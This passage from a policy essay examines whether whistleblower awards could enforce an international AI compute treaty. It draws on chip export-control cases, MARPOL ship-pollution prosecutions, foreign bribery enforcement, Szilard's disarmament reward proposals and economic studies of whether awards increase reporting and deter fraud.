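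The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, urged supporters to stop FinCEN's proposed rules from "nullifying" the law behind the programme. The appeal accompanies *NWC's 'Prosecutions' Proposal Gains Global Momentum* (Lee, 2025), which describes the group's campaign for other countries to grant awards of at least 10% of recovered proceeds. Awards under FinCEN's formula could fall below 10% when most of the recovery is forfeited property. The public could comment on FinCEN's proposal until early June 2026, and a final rule could change these terms.

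### Which treaty violations would these laws catch?

If inspectors monitored every declared chip, a government planning a secret training run would need chips they didn't know about, and smuggling is one way to get them. Awards based on export controls could apply even when the government itself runs the data centre, because its supplier might pay a fine even if the government never does. TSMC reportedly faces a penalty of more than $1 billion over the chips that went to Huawei, and a 30% award on $1 billion would be $300 million. The cooling engineer could therefore earn more by reporting the supplier named on the delivery notes than by reporting the number of racks.

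This works only if the government can collect money from the supplier. Grunewald acknowledges that many smugglers are small resellers with no American presence, which are hard to fine and may be unable to pay. He argues that larger companies, including foreign ones with American assets, would still give a programme enough cases to pursue.

Linking the award to a fine also discourages people from staging violations. Two partners who smuggled chips and reported themselves might pay a $10 million fine to collect at most $3 million. A flat award of $5 million for exposing any hidden cluster would lack this protection. The draft treaty would prohibit 17 unmonitored H100s in one place, and these cost about $530,000, so it would be profitable to build a cluster and report it. A treaty could prevent this by making the award rise with the number of chips found.

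Export-control awards would not cover a prohibited training run on lawfully acquired chips. An American laboratory that bought its chips at home could exceed the treaty's cap without exporting anything. A Chinese company could exceed the cap with chips made in China, or with imported chips if its licence allowed the work. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 American chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues, though none had shipped.

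A Commerce rule that took effect in November 2026 covers one use of chips already in place. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) explains that an overseas data centre may need a licence before it uses such chips to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China. The operator can therefore break the rule without moving any chips, and a tip that led to a fine could qualify for an award under the Senate's text. A law implementing an AI agreement could also require permission to use chips already in place, but based on the size of the training run rather than the customer's nationality.

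## Awards for breaches of the ship pollution and foreign bribery treaties

Since at least 1993, American courts have paid people for exposing breaches of MARPOL, the 1973 international treaty against pollution from ships. The United States enforces the treaty through the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships. Under *Penalties for violations* in the U.S. Code, a court may give up to half of a criminal fine to the person whose information led to the conviction. That ceiling is higher than the SEC's 30%, but the court may also give nothing.

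### From a discharge at sea to an award

Water collects in the bottom of a ship and mixes with oil from the engines. MARPOL requires the crew to filter this bilge water before pumping it into the sea, or to keep it aboard and unload it in port, and to log each operation in an oil record book. A crew that skips the filter saves its employer money, and people outside the crew are unlikely to see it happen.

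The Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Korotkiy* (2024) describes dumping from the *Donald*, a Liberian-flagged cargo ship that left South Korea for San Diego on 14 May 2022. Denys Korotkiy, the chief engineer, ordered the crew to pump bilge water straight into the ocean. A crew member emailed the US Coast Guard from the ship and told the captain he had done so. The captain and Korotkiy then tried to hide the dumping.

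When the ship docked on 31 May, Coast Guard officers interviewed the crew and compared the oil record book with the ship's alarm records. The book listed no transfers of bilge water for two months, although the alarms showed that the water had risen dangerously high. It also listed two transfers in the last week of the voyage, when no alarm had indicated a need for one. The Coast Guard believed that the email had prompted these false entries. A jury convicted Korotkiy on three counts.

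The United States could not prosecute Korotkiy for the dumping itself, because a country where a ship docks can punish only violations in its own waters. Liberia, where the ship was registered, could punish them anywhere. The relevant American charge was that he had a false record book when the ship entered San Diego. Winston & Strawn's *DOJ Reaffirms, Expands Vessel Pollution Initiative* says of such cases that "it is the lying that provides the basis for these prosecutions". Korotkiy argued that the duty to "maintain" the book only required him to preserve it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected that argument by two votes to one. Four other appeals courts had already done so, the first in 2008.

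The Act also makes it likely that the government will collect the fine, on which any award depends. If officials have reasonable cause to suspect a violation, they can stop the ship from leaving until its owner posts a bond. The owners of the *Donald* posted $1.1 million, according to The Maritime Executive's *Six Seafarers Witnesses in a MARPOL Case are “Stuck” in San Diego* (2022). The SEC can't secure payment by detaining a ship, which is one reason its informants can receive nothing even after winning a case.

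### Overseas Shipholding and Princess

In 2007 Overseas Shipholding Group, a tanker company, agreed to pay $37 million over illegal discharges involving 12 of its ships. The Department of Justice's *Tanker Company Sentenced for Concealing Deliberate Vessel Pollution* (2007) lists a $27.8 million criminal fine and $9.2 million for marine environmental projects. A judge in Boston awarded 12 current and former crew members $437,500 each, or $5.25 million in total, about 19% of the criminal fine. Because the company had broken other laws too, only part of the fine came under the Act, and the judge could draw only on that part for the awards.

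Because the awards were equal, the court did not have to rank the 12 men's contributions, which were very different. On one tanker, the chief engineer threatened a fitter's job to make him build a pipe that bypassed the filter, and the fitter then recorded the dates of the discharges in a secret journal. Four men on another ship called a Coast Guard hotline together. The company was about to send one ship's fourth engineer home to the Philippines after he complained, but he reached the Coast Guard with help from a hotel night clerk.

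The Princess Cruise Lines case began in August 2013, when a newly hired engineer on the *Caribbean Princess* photographed a similar pipe. The crew had used it to dump about 4,200 gallons of oily waste 23 miles off the English coast. The engineer quit when the ship reached Southampton, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Princess Cruises to pay $40-million fine for dumping oily waste* (2016). He reported the dumping to the British coastguard agency, which passed his evidence to American authorities. Inspectors boarded the ship in England and again in New York, and crew members lied to them both times.

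Princess pleaded guilty in December 2016. The Department of Justice's *Cruise Line Ordered to Pay $40 Million for Illegal Dumping* reports that a judge in Miami later imposed a $40 million penalty and awarded the engineer $1 million, or 2.5% of the penalty. He had waited more than three years for the award.

His case is a useful precedent for an AI agreement because he reported to one country and another paid him. An engineer who discovered a hidden data centre could go to whichever government she could reach safely, if the law allowed a court in another country to give her an award for her report. The amounts are less encouraging. On a $40 million fine, she would receive $1 million at the Princess percentage and about $7.6 million at the Overseas Shipholding percentage. If reporting cost her $1 million, she would only break even at the Princess percentage, and she could not know in advance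 which percentage to expect.

### How many cases begin with the crew

Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, an American law firm that represents whistleblowers, reviewed the court records of 100 prosecutions under the Act between 1993 and 2017 and credited whistleblowers with 76 of them (Whistleblower Network News, *Whistleblower Detection Credited in 76% of Last 100 APPS Cases*, 2018). The firm found that courts had awarded 206 people more than $33 million, an average of about $160,000 each. Informants from outside the United States accounted for 70% of the cases and Americans for 3%. The firm had not established the nationality of the rest.

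The firm has a commercial interest in a high count. But Maritime Professional's *Whistleblower Awards* (2012), an article critical of the awards, reports that the Justice Department also attributed more than half of its prosecutions over oily water to whistleblowers. On either figure, crew members started most of these cases. Neither figure shows how much dumping went unreported, or how many of these people would have come forward without the prospect of money.

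Most awards are modest. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *APPS Whistleblower Award* (2020) lists 75 cases, with a median award of $250,000 that several crew members might have to share. *Stop Shipping Pollution*, from the National Whistleblower Center, whose chairman is a partner in the same firm, puts the average award at 28.8% of the money collected. But the $33 million in awards is only about 12% of the $270 million in total sanctions that the firm counted. The average is probably higher because it gives a small fine as much weight as a very large one, so an insider who exposes a large violation may receive less than 28.8%.

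### What happens to the witnesses

In September 2004 the crew of the *Katerina* told dockworkers in California that officers had ordered them to dump oil, sewage and rubbish at sea. According to the trade magazine Professional Mariner, the shipowner stopped paying for their hotel in November because the order requiring it to do so had expired. The next day, federal marshals took all 13 to court in shackles, which the government called standard procedure. The crew spent a night in immigration detention. A port chaplain then persuaded a judge to release them into his care, and they slept on the floor of a seafarers' centre. They had received no wages since October, and many believed that shipowners had blacklisted them.

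Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto list a $250,000 award in a case against the same shipowner. If all 13 shared it equally, each received about $19,000.

To recover a ship during an investigation, the owner now usually signs an agreement with the Coast Guard to post a bond, put eight to ten crew members ashore as witnesses, and cover their wages and hotels until the investigation ends. The crew members do not sign the agreement, but they have to surrender their passports. The National Law Review's *MARPOL SOS* (2024) explains that the Coast Guard limited these stays to 120 days from about 2001, then dropped the limit around 2010 because some defence lawyers were using it to cause delay. Between 2010 and 2023, the average time from the first inspection to a guilty plea or indictment was 265 days. In the *Donald* case, six uncharged seafarers were still in San Diego after seven months.

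This adds a burden to reporting that an award doesn't remove. An informant may lose most of a year, and so may colleagues who didn't report and get no award. Prosecutors prefer live testimony because a jury can watch the witness under cross-examination, but crew members may wait for months and never be called. In one Delaware case, according to Chalos & Co's *Foreign Seafarers as Material Witnesses*, a court let the crew record their testimony after several months and go home. They came back for the trial, and the government called none of them.

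An AI agreement could require authorities to record sworn testimony within a few weeks of an inspection. An engineer who had left her country to report could then settle and work elsewhere, and technicians who had just been on shift could return to their families.

### The shipowners' objections

Shipowners complain that awards encourage crew members to let pollution continue. Maritime Professional described crew members who gathered photographs for months and waited until they reached an American port "to cash in", when they could have had the problem fixed by telling a manager ashore. In a Texas case, one man gave the Coast Guard hundreds of photographs days after signing a company form stating that he knew of no violations. The government asked the court to award him $500,000, and it awarded $200,000.

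Some delay is reasonable, however. An engineer on one Overseas Shipholding tanker complained to the company in writing in 2002, yet the charges covered discharges on the company's ships until 2006. The engineer whom the company planned to send home also complained internally first. The chief engineer of the *Caribbean Princess* conducted a sham inquiry while holding up a sign to warn his staff that headquarters was listening.

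The Act gives courts no rules for weighing a delay in reporting, whereas the SEC's rules list it as a reason to reduce an award. An AI agreement should follow the SEC, since a prohibited training run can be over in days. But it should count the delay from the day the insider could first report safely. A technician at a guarded site without private internet access may need months to get a safe chance to report.

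Another objection is that the United States has taken over a job that MARPOL gave to the countries where ships are registered. TradeWinds, a shipping newspaper, made this argument about the *Donald*. American courts have answered that a country has always been able to punish crimes committed in its own ports. That reasoning is sound when the crime is presenting a false record book, but it took sixteen years of litigation in five appeals courts to establish. The drafters of an AI agreement could avoid similar litigation by stating that any party may punish a false record presented to its officials.

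### The foreign bribery convention

The Anti-Bribery Convention of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, requires its parties to make it a crime to bribe foreign officials for business. The American law against such bribery, the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, covers foreign companies whose shares trade on American exchanges and requires listed companies to keep accurate accounts. A company that records a bribe as a consulting fee breaks the accounting rule too, and investigators may find the false entry easier to prove than the bribe.

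The SEC enforces the Act against listed companies and pays informants its usual share. A bookkeeper in Jakarta who exposed bribes by a European company listed in New York could therefore claim an award.

She could lose that award by telling a journalist first. Kayla Svihovec, a whistleblower lawyer, warns in *With Global Anti-Corruption Efforts at Risk, Experts Push for Stronger Whistleblower Protections* (Jonsson, 2025) that a source no longer qualifies if officials read the story and open an investigation before the source files a report. This danger is common, since news reports gave rise to 20% of successful foreign bribery cases in an OECD study that Jonsson cites. An AI agreement could give sources who go to a journalist first 120 days to file, as the SEC does for people who report to their own company first.

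The bribery awards also depend on one government's willingness to bring cases. In February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to open no new investigations under the Act for 180 days, unless the attorney general made an exception. In June the department issued guidelines for new cases, giving priority to bribery that involved criminal cartels or harmed American companies or national security. Jonsson reports that in November the whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn was still asking what would happen "if the US backs off", since no other country had matched its efforts.

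Ship pollution cases continued in the same year. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Eagle Ship Management, LLC, et al* records a $1.75 million fine in October 2025, after a crew member used social media to report a discharge near New Orleans. Companies can therefore expect the same government to enforce one treaty and neglect another. An AI agreement would be especially vulnerable to such neglect, because a government may regard its leading AI company as a national asset. If several parties had award laws and could each punish the same company, an informant would not depend on any one party to act. Organisations in India, Indonesia, Nigeria, the United Kingdom and other countries support the National Whistleblower Center's campaign for award laws against corruption, according to Lee.

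### Where one country could reach an AI violator

Reports of violations of both treaties can lead to awards because the violator needs something from a country that enforces them. A cargo ship has to dock, and a large company may want American investors. An AI developer can train a model without a port or American investors, so the parties to an AI agreement would need to find something else that the developer wants from them.

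Selling the model abroad is the closest equivalent to a port call. A party to the treaty could require every company that sells an AI model in its territory to file a signed record of the computation used to train it. Suppose a company uses 10^25 operations in a country that ignores the draft treaty's cap of 10^24, then files a record in a second country showing only 10^24. The second country could punish the false record without having to prosecute the training run, and an engineer who supplied the original logs could share in the fine. That country could also suspend sales until the company posted a bond.

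A permanent or lengthy ban would be a stronger threat, but it would raise no money for an award. After a crew member's phone pictures exposed dumping from the cargo ship *Americana*, four companies lost access to American waters for five years, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The $137,500 award that Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto list for the case had to come from a fine. A country that excluded an AI company from its market should therefore also fine it.

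A country that enforces the agreement could also reach a developer through its cloud provider. If a company rents chips from a provider in that country, the country could require the provider to log large training runs and could fine either company for falsifying the logs. The provider's technicians would then be potential informants. Export controls allow similar enforcement against chip suppliers, as the TSMC case shows. None of these measures would catch a company that trained on its own domestic chips and used the model only internally.

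Enforcement against a state-run project would be even harder, and the two treaties offer little help. MARPOL exempts warships and other government ships in non-commercial service. The Anti-Bribery Convention requires countries to punish the people who pay bribes, not the foreign officials who take them. A government that trained a model in its own facility on domestically made chips would have no sales to suspend and no shares listed abroad.

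The government's contractors might still be fined. If the cooling engineer's employer also worked in another party's data centres, that country could require the firm to declare every large AI hall it had served anywhere, and fine it for leaving one out. The engineer could then claim a share of the fine, even though nobody could fine her government. A careful government would avoid this by hiring only firms with no foreign business, and she could then hope only for a fixed-sum award.

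## Government rewards for information on foreign weapons programmes

If the cooling engineer's own government built the hall, she would need a fixed-sum award, which a government can pay from its own budget. Scientists and lawyers designed such awards for nuclear disarmament around 1960. The United States offers similar rewards for information on smuggled atomic weapons, terrorists and war criminals.

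### Citizens as inspectors

Disarmament planners in the 1950s doubted that inspectors could search an entire country for hidden weapons. In *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958), Columbia University professor Seymour Melman estimated that secretly building 200 to 400 large missiles would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years of work, and one defector could expose the effort. He proposed "inspection by the people", under which citizens would have a legal duty to report violations to international inspectors. Informants would get protection and help with moving abroad. The inspectors would mail themselves test letters to check that the government wasn't intercepting reports. His scheme did not include payment for informants.

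Polls for the study gave some reason to think that people would report without a reward. In six countries, between 50% (Britain) and 83% (Japan) said they would report someone who was secretly making forbidden weapons. But it is easy to say so to a pollster, and Melman acknowledged that he couldn't predict how many would act. He had no poll from the Soviet Union, where he expected little help from citizens unless conditions changed.

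Two American lawyers, Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, provided for payment in *World Peace Through World Law*, their plan for a stronger United Nations. Under the clause, quoted in Rotblat's *Societal Verification* (1993), anyone who knew of a violation would have to report it to UN inspectors, and the General Assembly would make rules on rewards and asylum. Like Article X of the draft AI treaty, the clause does not specify the size of the reward.

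Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who campaigned against nuclear weapons, supported citizen reporting but worried that money would encourage false reports. He suggested that inspectors ignore anonymous reports and check an informant's good faith before acting. This would exclude engineers who are afraid to give their names, and the SEC's rule on anonymous reports would suit them better.

### Szilard's million dollars

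In *On Disarmament*, the physicist Leo Szilard (1961), who had worked on the American atomic bomb, imagined the president telling Americans on television that they had a patriotic duty to report secret violations. Anyone who disclosed a major violation would receive $1 million (roughly $11 million in today's money) from the president's contingency fund, free of income tax, and could take the money abroad.

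Szilard had discussed citizen reporting with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in October 1960. After further talks in Moscow, he was convinced that the Soviet government would seriously consider it. He was less sure that Soviet citizens would believe the offer of a reward. An American president could plausibly blame a hidden bomb on an overzealous agency, but people in the Soviet Union might doubt that any agency would act against orders, and so might suspect that the reward was a trap.

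His story *The Voice of the Dolphins* (Distributed Proofreaders Canada edition, 2019) describes a more detailed scheme. Russian scientists propose that an international commission open offices in every Russian city, where informants could bring their families and make a statement. If the commission found that the information revealed a violation, the Russian government would immediately deposit $1 million with it, recoverable only by proving the information wrong. Informants who stayed in Russia would report to the commission every six months, to show that they had not been arrested or shot, and would collect an instalment each time. Harming an informant would itself violate the agreement, and anyone who reported it would earn another $1 million.

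An AI agreement could pay its awards in instalments. Suppose the treaty body owed an engineer $5 million for reporting a violation and paid it in 20 half-yearly instalments of $250,000. If she missed an appointment to collect a payment, the treaty body would have a reason to look for her. But her visits would also identify her to the police, who could threaten her parents and still let her collect the money, so she would miss no appointments. She would be safer taking a large first payment and leaving the country.

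The deposit would be harder to copy, because a government that had ordered the violation could refuse to pay it. *Arms Control Procedure* (Portnoy, 1971) doubted that anyone could deliver a reward, or protect an informant's right to travel, against the will of a hostile government. Another party could pay an engineer who had already escaped, but nobody outside the country could force its government to let an engineer leave.

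### Testing a reward before relying on it

Another problem Szilard saw with his reward was that people would get tired of looking for bombs if nobody had hidden any. He proposed a game to keep them interested and to measure how well they searched. The American government would appoint committees of three to seven people, and each committee would hide a real bomb or rocket. Members could lie and make threats to protect the secret, and would earn double their normal salary for as long as they kept it. Citizens would receive a substantial reward for finding the weapon.

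For each hidden weapon, the government would give the international commission a sealed, numbered envelope containing a description of the hiding place. It would also include envelopes containing blank paper. When someone found a weapon, the government would identify the matching envelope to prove that the weapon belonged to the game. Other countries could periodically open a random sample of envelopes, see how many weapons were still hidden, and estimate how long an illegal weapon would stay secret.

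The same test could work for AI chips. If a government hid 20 small clusters and people reported 15 of them within a year, each cluster had a 25% chance of staying hidden for that year. At a constant rate, its chance of staying hidden for two years would be about 6%. The game would probably make the reward look more effective than it is, because in a real violation the government could choose its most loyal staff and imprison anyone who talked. Szilard was therefore too optimistic in arguing that a government could hide illegal bombs no better than it hid the ones in the game.

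If people rarely reported test clusters when it was safe to do so, the parties shouldn't rely on them to report real violations. Hiding a few racks of chips is much less dangerous than hiding a nuclear weapon, so governments could run the test before signing a treaty. They would have to bar the people who hid the racks, and their relatives, from claiming the reward.

Without such a test, nobody can tell what an unclaimed reward means. After invading Iraq in 2003, the United States offered money for information about hidden weapons. Silence from Iraqi scientists could have meant that they were afraid or that they had nothing to reveal. Only a long search of the country showed that there were no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

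Money did persuade Iraqis to reveal other secrets. In July 2003 the United States offered $15 million for each of Saddam Hussein's two sons. An informant revealed their location within three weeks, and the government agreed to pay the full $30 million. But Saddam had already fallen and American troops controlled the country, whereas an engineer reporting a violation of an AI agreement would have to inform on a government that was still in power.

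### The 1955 law on smuggled atomic weapons

The US Congress created a fixed-sum award before any of these proposals. The *Atomic Weapons Rewards Act of 1955* provides up to $500,000 for original information about atomic weapons, plutonium or enriched uranium that someone has illegally made in the United States or brought into it, or has attempted to. The government can pay the award without convicting anyone or collecting a fine and, for an attempt, without finding the material.

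A board of five decided on awards under the original Act. Its members were the secretary of the treasury, the secretary of defense, the attorney general, the director of central intelligence and a member of the Atomic Energy Commission. The president had to approve any award of $50,000 or more. If the informant was a foreigner, the secretary of state, the attorney general and the director of central intelligence could jointly admit them and their immediate family as permanent residents, regardless of the usual immigration rules. An AI agreement could copy this provision, since an engineer who reports a violation might need a visa sooner than the money.

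The Act, which Congress amended in 1974, is still in force. According to US Code's *War and National Defense*, it now also covers illegal exports and conspiracies, and the attorney general has replaced the board. The maximum reward is still $500,000, but matching its 1955 value would take around $6 million. A government that sets a fixed sum for rewards under an AI agreement should tie it to inflation.

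*Atomic Weapons and Special Nuclear Materials Rewards Regulations* (Code of Federal Regulations, 1982) explains how the attorney general sets the amount of a reward. A committee of Justice Department officials considers how much material the government recovered or could recover, how dangerous it was, how good the information was, and how hard the information was to obtain. The last factor is not on the SEC's list, but it would suit a treaty because a technician at a guarded site takes a greater risk than someone who notices an undeclared data hall from the road.

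The Act does not reward information about a bomb factory in another country unless the plot also involves the United States. A similar law for AI would cover a hidden American data centre but not a Chinese one. The Act also gives little evidence about whether such rewards work. Neither the Act nor the regulations require the government to publish awards, and the money comes from intelligence funds, so the government could have paid someone without the public knowing.

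### Rewards for Justice and wanted war criminals

The US State Department offers money for information from abroad through Rewards for Justice. Under the US Code, the secretary of state "may pay" a reward, so the government decides whether to pay. The programme at first sought information about terrorism, but the department has also used it to learn how North Korea and Iran evade sanctions, including through trade that supports their weapons programmes. It advertises these offers publicly but seldom reveals who received money or what they disclosed, so outsiders can't tell whether the offers have exposed any weapons work.

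Independent human rights experts have also criticised how the programme chooses its targets. Global Issues' *UN experts urge US to align anti-terrorism programme with international law* (2021) describes their complaints that it seeks information on people whom the United States has linked to terrorism but not charged with a crime. Alena Douhan, a UN special rapporteur, objected that many of them had been denied due process. An AI agreement could largely avoid this problem by offering rewards for training records and the location of undeclared chips, rather than for information on named engineers.

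American rewards have also supported international courts, which have no police of their own. In 2000 the United States offered up to $5 million for information leading to the arrest of Ratko Mladić, a Bosnian Serb general charged by the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In 2013 it made the same offer for Joseph Kony, a Ugandan rebel leader charged by the International Criminal Court, even though the United States is not a member.

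An AI agreement could usefully divide the work in the same way, with one government offering the money and an international body deciding whether the accusation is true. But Serbian authorities didn't arrest Mladić until 2011, and Kony was still free more than a decade after the American offer. A state that wants to hide a data centre could protect it at least as well as supporters protected the two men.

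### A fixed sum or a share of the fine?

An award that isn't a share of the violator's fine is safe if the violator can't or won't pay, but an engineer who reports a violation may still not know how much she will get. Szilard promised exactly $1 million. The 1955 Act provides an award "not to exceed $500,000", so the attorney general could award only $5,000. The SEC must award at least 10% of the money collected.

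Her legal position would be weaker too. The 1955 Act sets no minimum reward, although its wording (an informant "shall be rewarded") sounds stronger than the "may pay" in the Senate's chip-smuggling bill. Since 1974 no court has been able to review the attorney general's decision, whereas SEC claimants can appeal a refusal. A treaty could give the engineer more certainty by setting a minimum reward that rises with the size of the site, starting at, for example, $1 million for any confirmed undeclared site of more than 500 chips.

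Fixed sums should be faster to pay because the government doesn't have to win a case first. The engineer who reported the *Caribbean Princess* waited more than three years for his $1 million. Under the 1955 Act, the Justice Department committee normally has 60 days to recommend an award. But the attorney general and the president have no deadline, so a politically awkward claim could wait indefinitely.

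Paying without a trial also makes it easier to keep the engineer's name secret, since she doesn't have to testify. But other insiders then can't see whether the government keeps its promises. The government could publish the number of awards and their total value every few years, without names or places. If it made only one or two awards in that time, it should wait longer, because even a total might help the accused government identify the informant.

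### Is it espionage?

A government may regard a rival's reward as payment for spying, whatever the agreement's rules on violations. Szilard considered this problem when he suggested that countries let foreign governments employ their citizens as undercover inspectors. He argued that such an inspector, unlike a spy, would also serve his own country by helping it prove that it was keeping the agreement. The inspectors would be immune from arrest. They would register with the international commission, which would reveal a few names at random each year so that the FBI could check that those inspectors weren't engaged in subversion.

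His argument assumed almost complete disarmament, after which the United States would have no military secrets to protect. An AI agreement would leave governments with many secrets, including military uses of AI and the designs of permitted models. The engineer might reveal some of them while reporting the hall. The treaty could limit this by listing the information eligible for a reward, such as addresses, chip counts, power use and training logs, and by excluding model weights and source code.

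Supporters of rewards can reply that arms control treaties already let states use intelligence they gather about one another. The 1996 nuclear test ban, which has not entered into force, allows parties to use information from "national technical means", such as satellites and seismic sensors, but requires them to respect one another's sovereignty. Unlike satellite photography, a reward may lead an engineer to break the law. The treaty is therefore a better precedent for using intelligence in general than for paying informants.

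Portnoy relied more on intelligence. He proposed sending citizens' reports to a rival of the accused state, which would compare them with its satellite images and information from its spies. Only serious cases would go further. He pointed out that the European Commission on Human Rights had rejected about 95% of some 4,600 applications without asking the accused governments to comment. Similar screening could protect an AI treaty body from constant false alarms. However, a rival could suppress reports that would embarrass its allies, so the treaty body should keep a copy of each report and be free to pursue it.

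A rival that paid the awards could be selective in the same way. The United States might offer $10 million for a hidden data centre in China and nothing for one in Nevada. The parties could avoid this by paying through a common fund, or by each offering the same award for violations on its own territory. In Szilard's story, the Americans respond to the Russian proposal by suggesting the same rewards for the United States. If each party made this offer at home, the engineer's own government would have publicly invited her report, which would make it harder to justify charging her with espionage. A government that refused would give the other parties a reason to inspect its data centres more closely.

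## Whether awards increase reporting and deter violations

Szilard and the drafters of the American award laws assumed that money would persuade people who would otherwise keep quiet to report violations. Economists have tested this mainly with records of fraud against the US government and investors. An award scheme may bring in many reports, most of them false, or bring in accurate reports without making violations rarer.

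### Do more people report?

Employees expose fraud much more often in health care than in other American industries, and awards are one possible reason. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, reading about 800 news articles on each case to identify who first exposed the fraud. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those elsewhere. Because the government pays so many medical bills, healthcare staff can often seek an award by bringing a qui tam suit under the False Claims Act. Employees whose companies deceived only shareholders usually had no award to claim in those years.

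Health care differs from other industries in more than its awards. Dyck and colleagues checked whether the gap could be explained by heavy regulation or by a flatter management structure that lets staff see more of what executives do, and found that neither explained it. But they had only 27 employee whistleblowers across all industries, so a few cases could change the percentages a lot. They also could not count undiscovered frauds. If auditors and journalists are bad at spotting false medical bills, employees will account for more of the discoveries in health care even if they are no more willing to report fraud than employees elsewhere.

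In 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress gave employees of listed companies new protection but no awards for reporting fraud. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence in the same data that employees exposed more fraud afterwards. With so few cases and only two years of data after the change, they could easily have missed a modest effect.

A better test compares the same courts before and after awards become more generous. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) used three appeals court rulings that made False Claims Act suits more lucrative in some parts of the United States. The first, in 1994, removed the government's veto over settlements in cases it had declined to join. Another let whistleblowers claim more in damages than they had first alleged, and the third allowed penalties far larger than the damages. The sample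 covered 5,138 suits filed between 1994 and 2012.

Courts affected by the rulings received 6.9% more suits. The average district court received about three suits a year, so this is roughly one extra suit per court every five years. Dey and colleagues found no matching fall in other districts, which suggests that whistleblowers were not just moving their cases to the most generous courts. Courts assign appeals judges to cases at random, so the rulings are unlikely to have followed local trends in fraud. However, the estimate rests on only three rulings, which is a small basis for generalizing.

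Nguyen and Perez (2018), in *Privatizing Plaintiffs*, found that the number of qui tam suits did not rise, although 19 states adopted their own laws allowing such suits between 2004 and 2016. They studied Medicaid, a health programme for people on low incomes that the federal and state governments fund together. In a state without its own award law, a whistleblower can claim a share of only the federal money. If the state pays half the cost of Medicaid, adopting an award law doubles a typical award from 10% to 20% of everything recovered.

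Nguyen and Perez concluded that people lacked the ability, rather than a reason, to identify and pursue a case. But few employees may have known that their state's law had changed, and the new laws may have deterred some fraud, leaving less to report. The sample also excluded suits that courts still kept secret.

These two results conflict less than they seem to. Federal law already offered awards in every state, so both studies measured the effect of increasing an existing award. An engineer who knows about a hidden data centre would be offered an award where there was none before. Only the healthcare comparison comes close to measuring the effect of a new award, and its design is the weakest of the three.

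The same uncertainty affects an American dispute about capping awards. Nobody has isolated the effect of very large awards, so neither side knows how many people a cap would discourage. The Institute for Legal Reform, an affiliate of the US Chamber of Commerce, recommends a limit of $15 million in *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020). It calculated that this limit would have saved the government at least $674 million in the ten largest cases of the previous 25 years. Taxpayers Against Fraud's *Importance of Whistleblowers to Reducing Fraud* (2012) had argued against a similar proposal, saying that even a 3% fall in recoveries would cost far more than a cap would save. The government has recovered more than $50 billion under the Act, so a fall of about 1.3% would cancel the $674 million saving.

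### Are the additional reports accurate?

Dyck and colleagues found that frivolous lawsuits were less common in health care, where awards are available, than in other industries. They counted a suit as frivolous if a court dismissed it or if it settled for less than $3 million. If awards mainly attracted speculative claims, frivolous suits should have been more common in health care.

Dey and colleagues found that as suits increased in the affected courts, the Justice Department's investigations there became 36.5% longer. The department usually drops a hopeless case early, so many more bad claims should have shortened the average investigation. The share of suits that the department joined also rose by 3.2%, and the share that settled rose by 3%.

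The increase in settlements is weaker evidence than the increase in investigation time. The 1994 ruling let whistleblowers settle some cases without the government's approval, which could produce more settlements even if the information were no better. It also gave the department a reason to join more cases, to police the settlement terms. Dey and colleagues found larger changes in whistleblowers' suits than in those the department brought by itself. This makes a general increase in enforcement an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out the loss of the government's veto.

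Information from insiders seems to help investigators prove a case. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) found higher fines and longer prison sentences when a whistleblower was involved. According to the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck, the data covered 1,133 firms that faced enforcement between 1978 and 2012, and 145 of the cases had a whistleblower. Compliance Week reported that an earlier version of the paper found penalties were 30% higher and prison sentences nearly twice as long.

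But most of those cases came before the SEC paid large awards, so they show the value of whistleblowers rather than of paying them. People may also be more willing to report the worst frauds, which would attract heavier penalties anyway. The evidence on speed is mixed. The published article reports that regulators began proceedings sooner when they had a whistleblower, but JD Supra says the earlier version found that the whole process took ten months longer. Both could be true if insiders help investigators start sooner but also give them much more to investigate.

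Most of this evidence comes from lawsuits, which require a lawyer and months of work. Sending a tip to an agency takes almost no money or effort, and agencies receive many useless ones. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), a law firm, notes that two people sent over 14,000 of the SEC's 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024 and nearly 7,000 of the 18,354 the year before. Everyone else sent about 11,000 in each year, according to Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* Because two people can more than double the total number of tips, it is a poor measure of whether an award scheme works.

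The SEC can permanently bar someone who files three frivolous applications for awards, and it barred five people in fiscal year 2025. However, the rule does not cover the tips themselves.

Tips were better in the Justice Department's award pilot. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* reports that the department received more than 300 tips in the four months after it expanded the programme in 2025, and judged that almost 40% deserved further investigation. An AI treaty body with the same results would still have to discard about 180 reports. Casey and Niblett, two legal scholars, point out that good tips can get lost among bad ones, so an award that attracts both may leave investigators worse off.

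None of these figures measures how many people lied. A court may dismiss an honest report for insufficient evidence, and a company may settle a weak case to avoid publicity. The research gives little support to the fear that awards mostly produce false accusations, but it can't rule out a small number of fabrications.

### Do awards make violations rarer?

A company may stop cheating when it learns that its staff can earn money by exposing it. This effect is hard to measure because deterred violations leave no cases to count. If reports fall after an award becomes available, people may be ignoring the award, or there may be fewer violations to report.

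Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, compared companies that the SEC's awards affected to different degrees. Before the awards began in 2011, 17 states and the District of Columbia already had laws offering awards for exposing fraud at companies in which the state pension fund had invested, so the SEC programme changed less for those companies than for others. Berger and Lee found that the probability of fraud fell by 12% to 22% at companies those laws did not cover, relative to companies they did.

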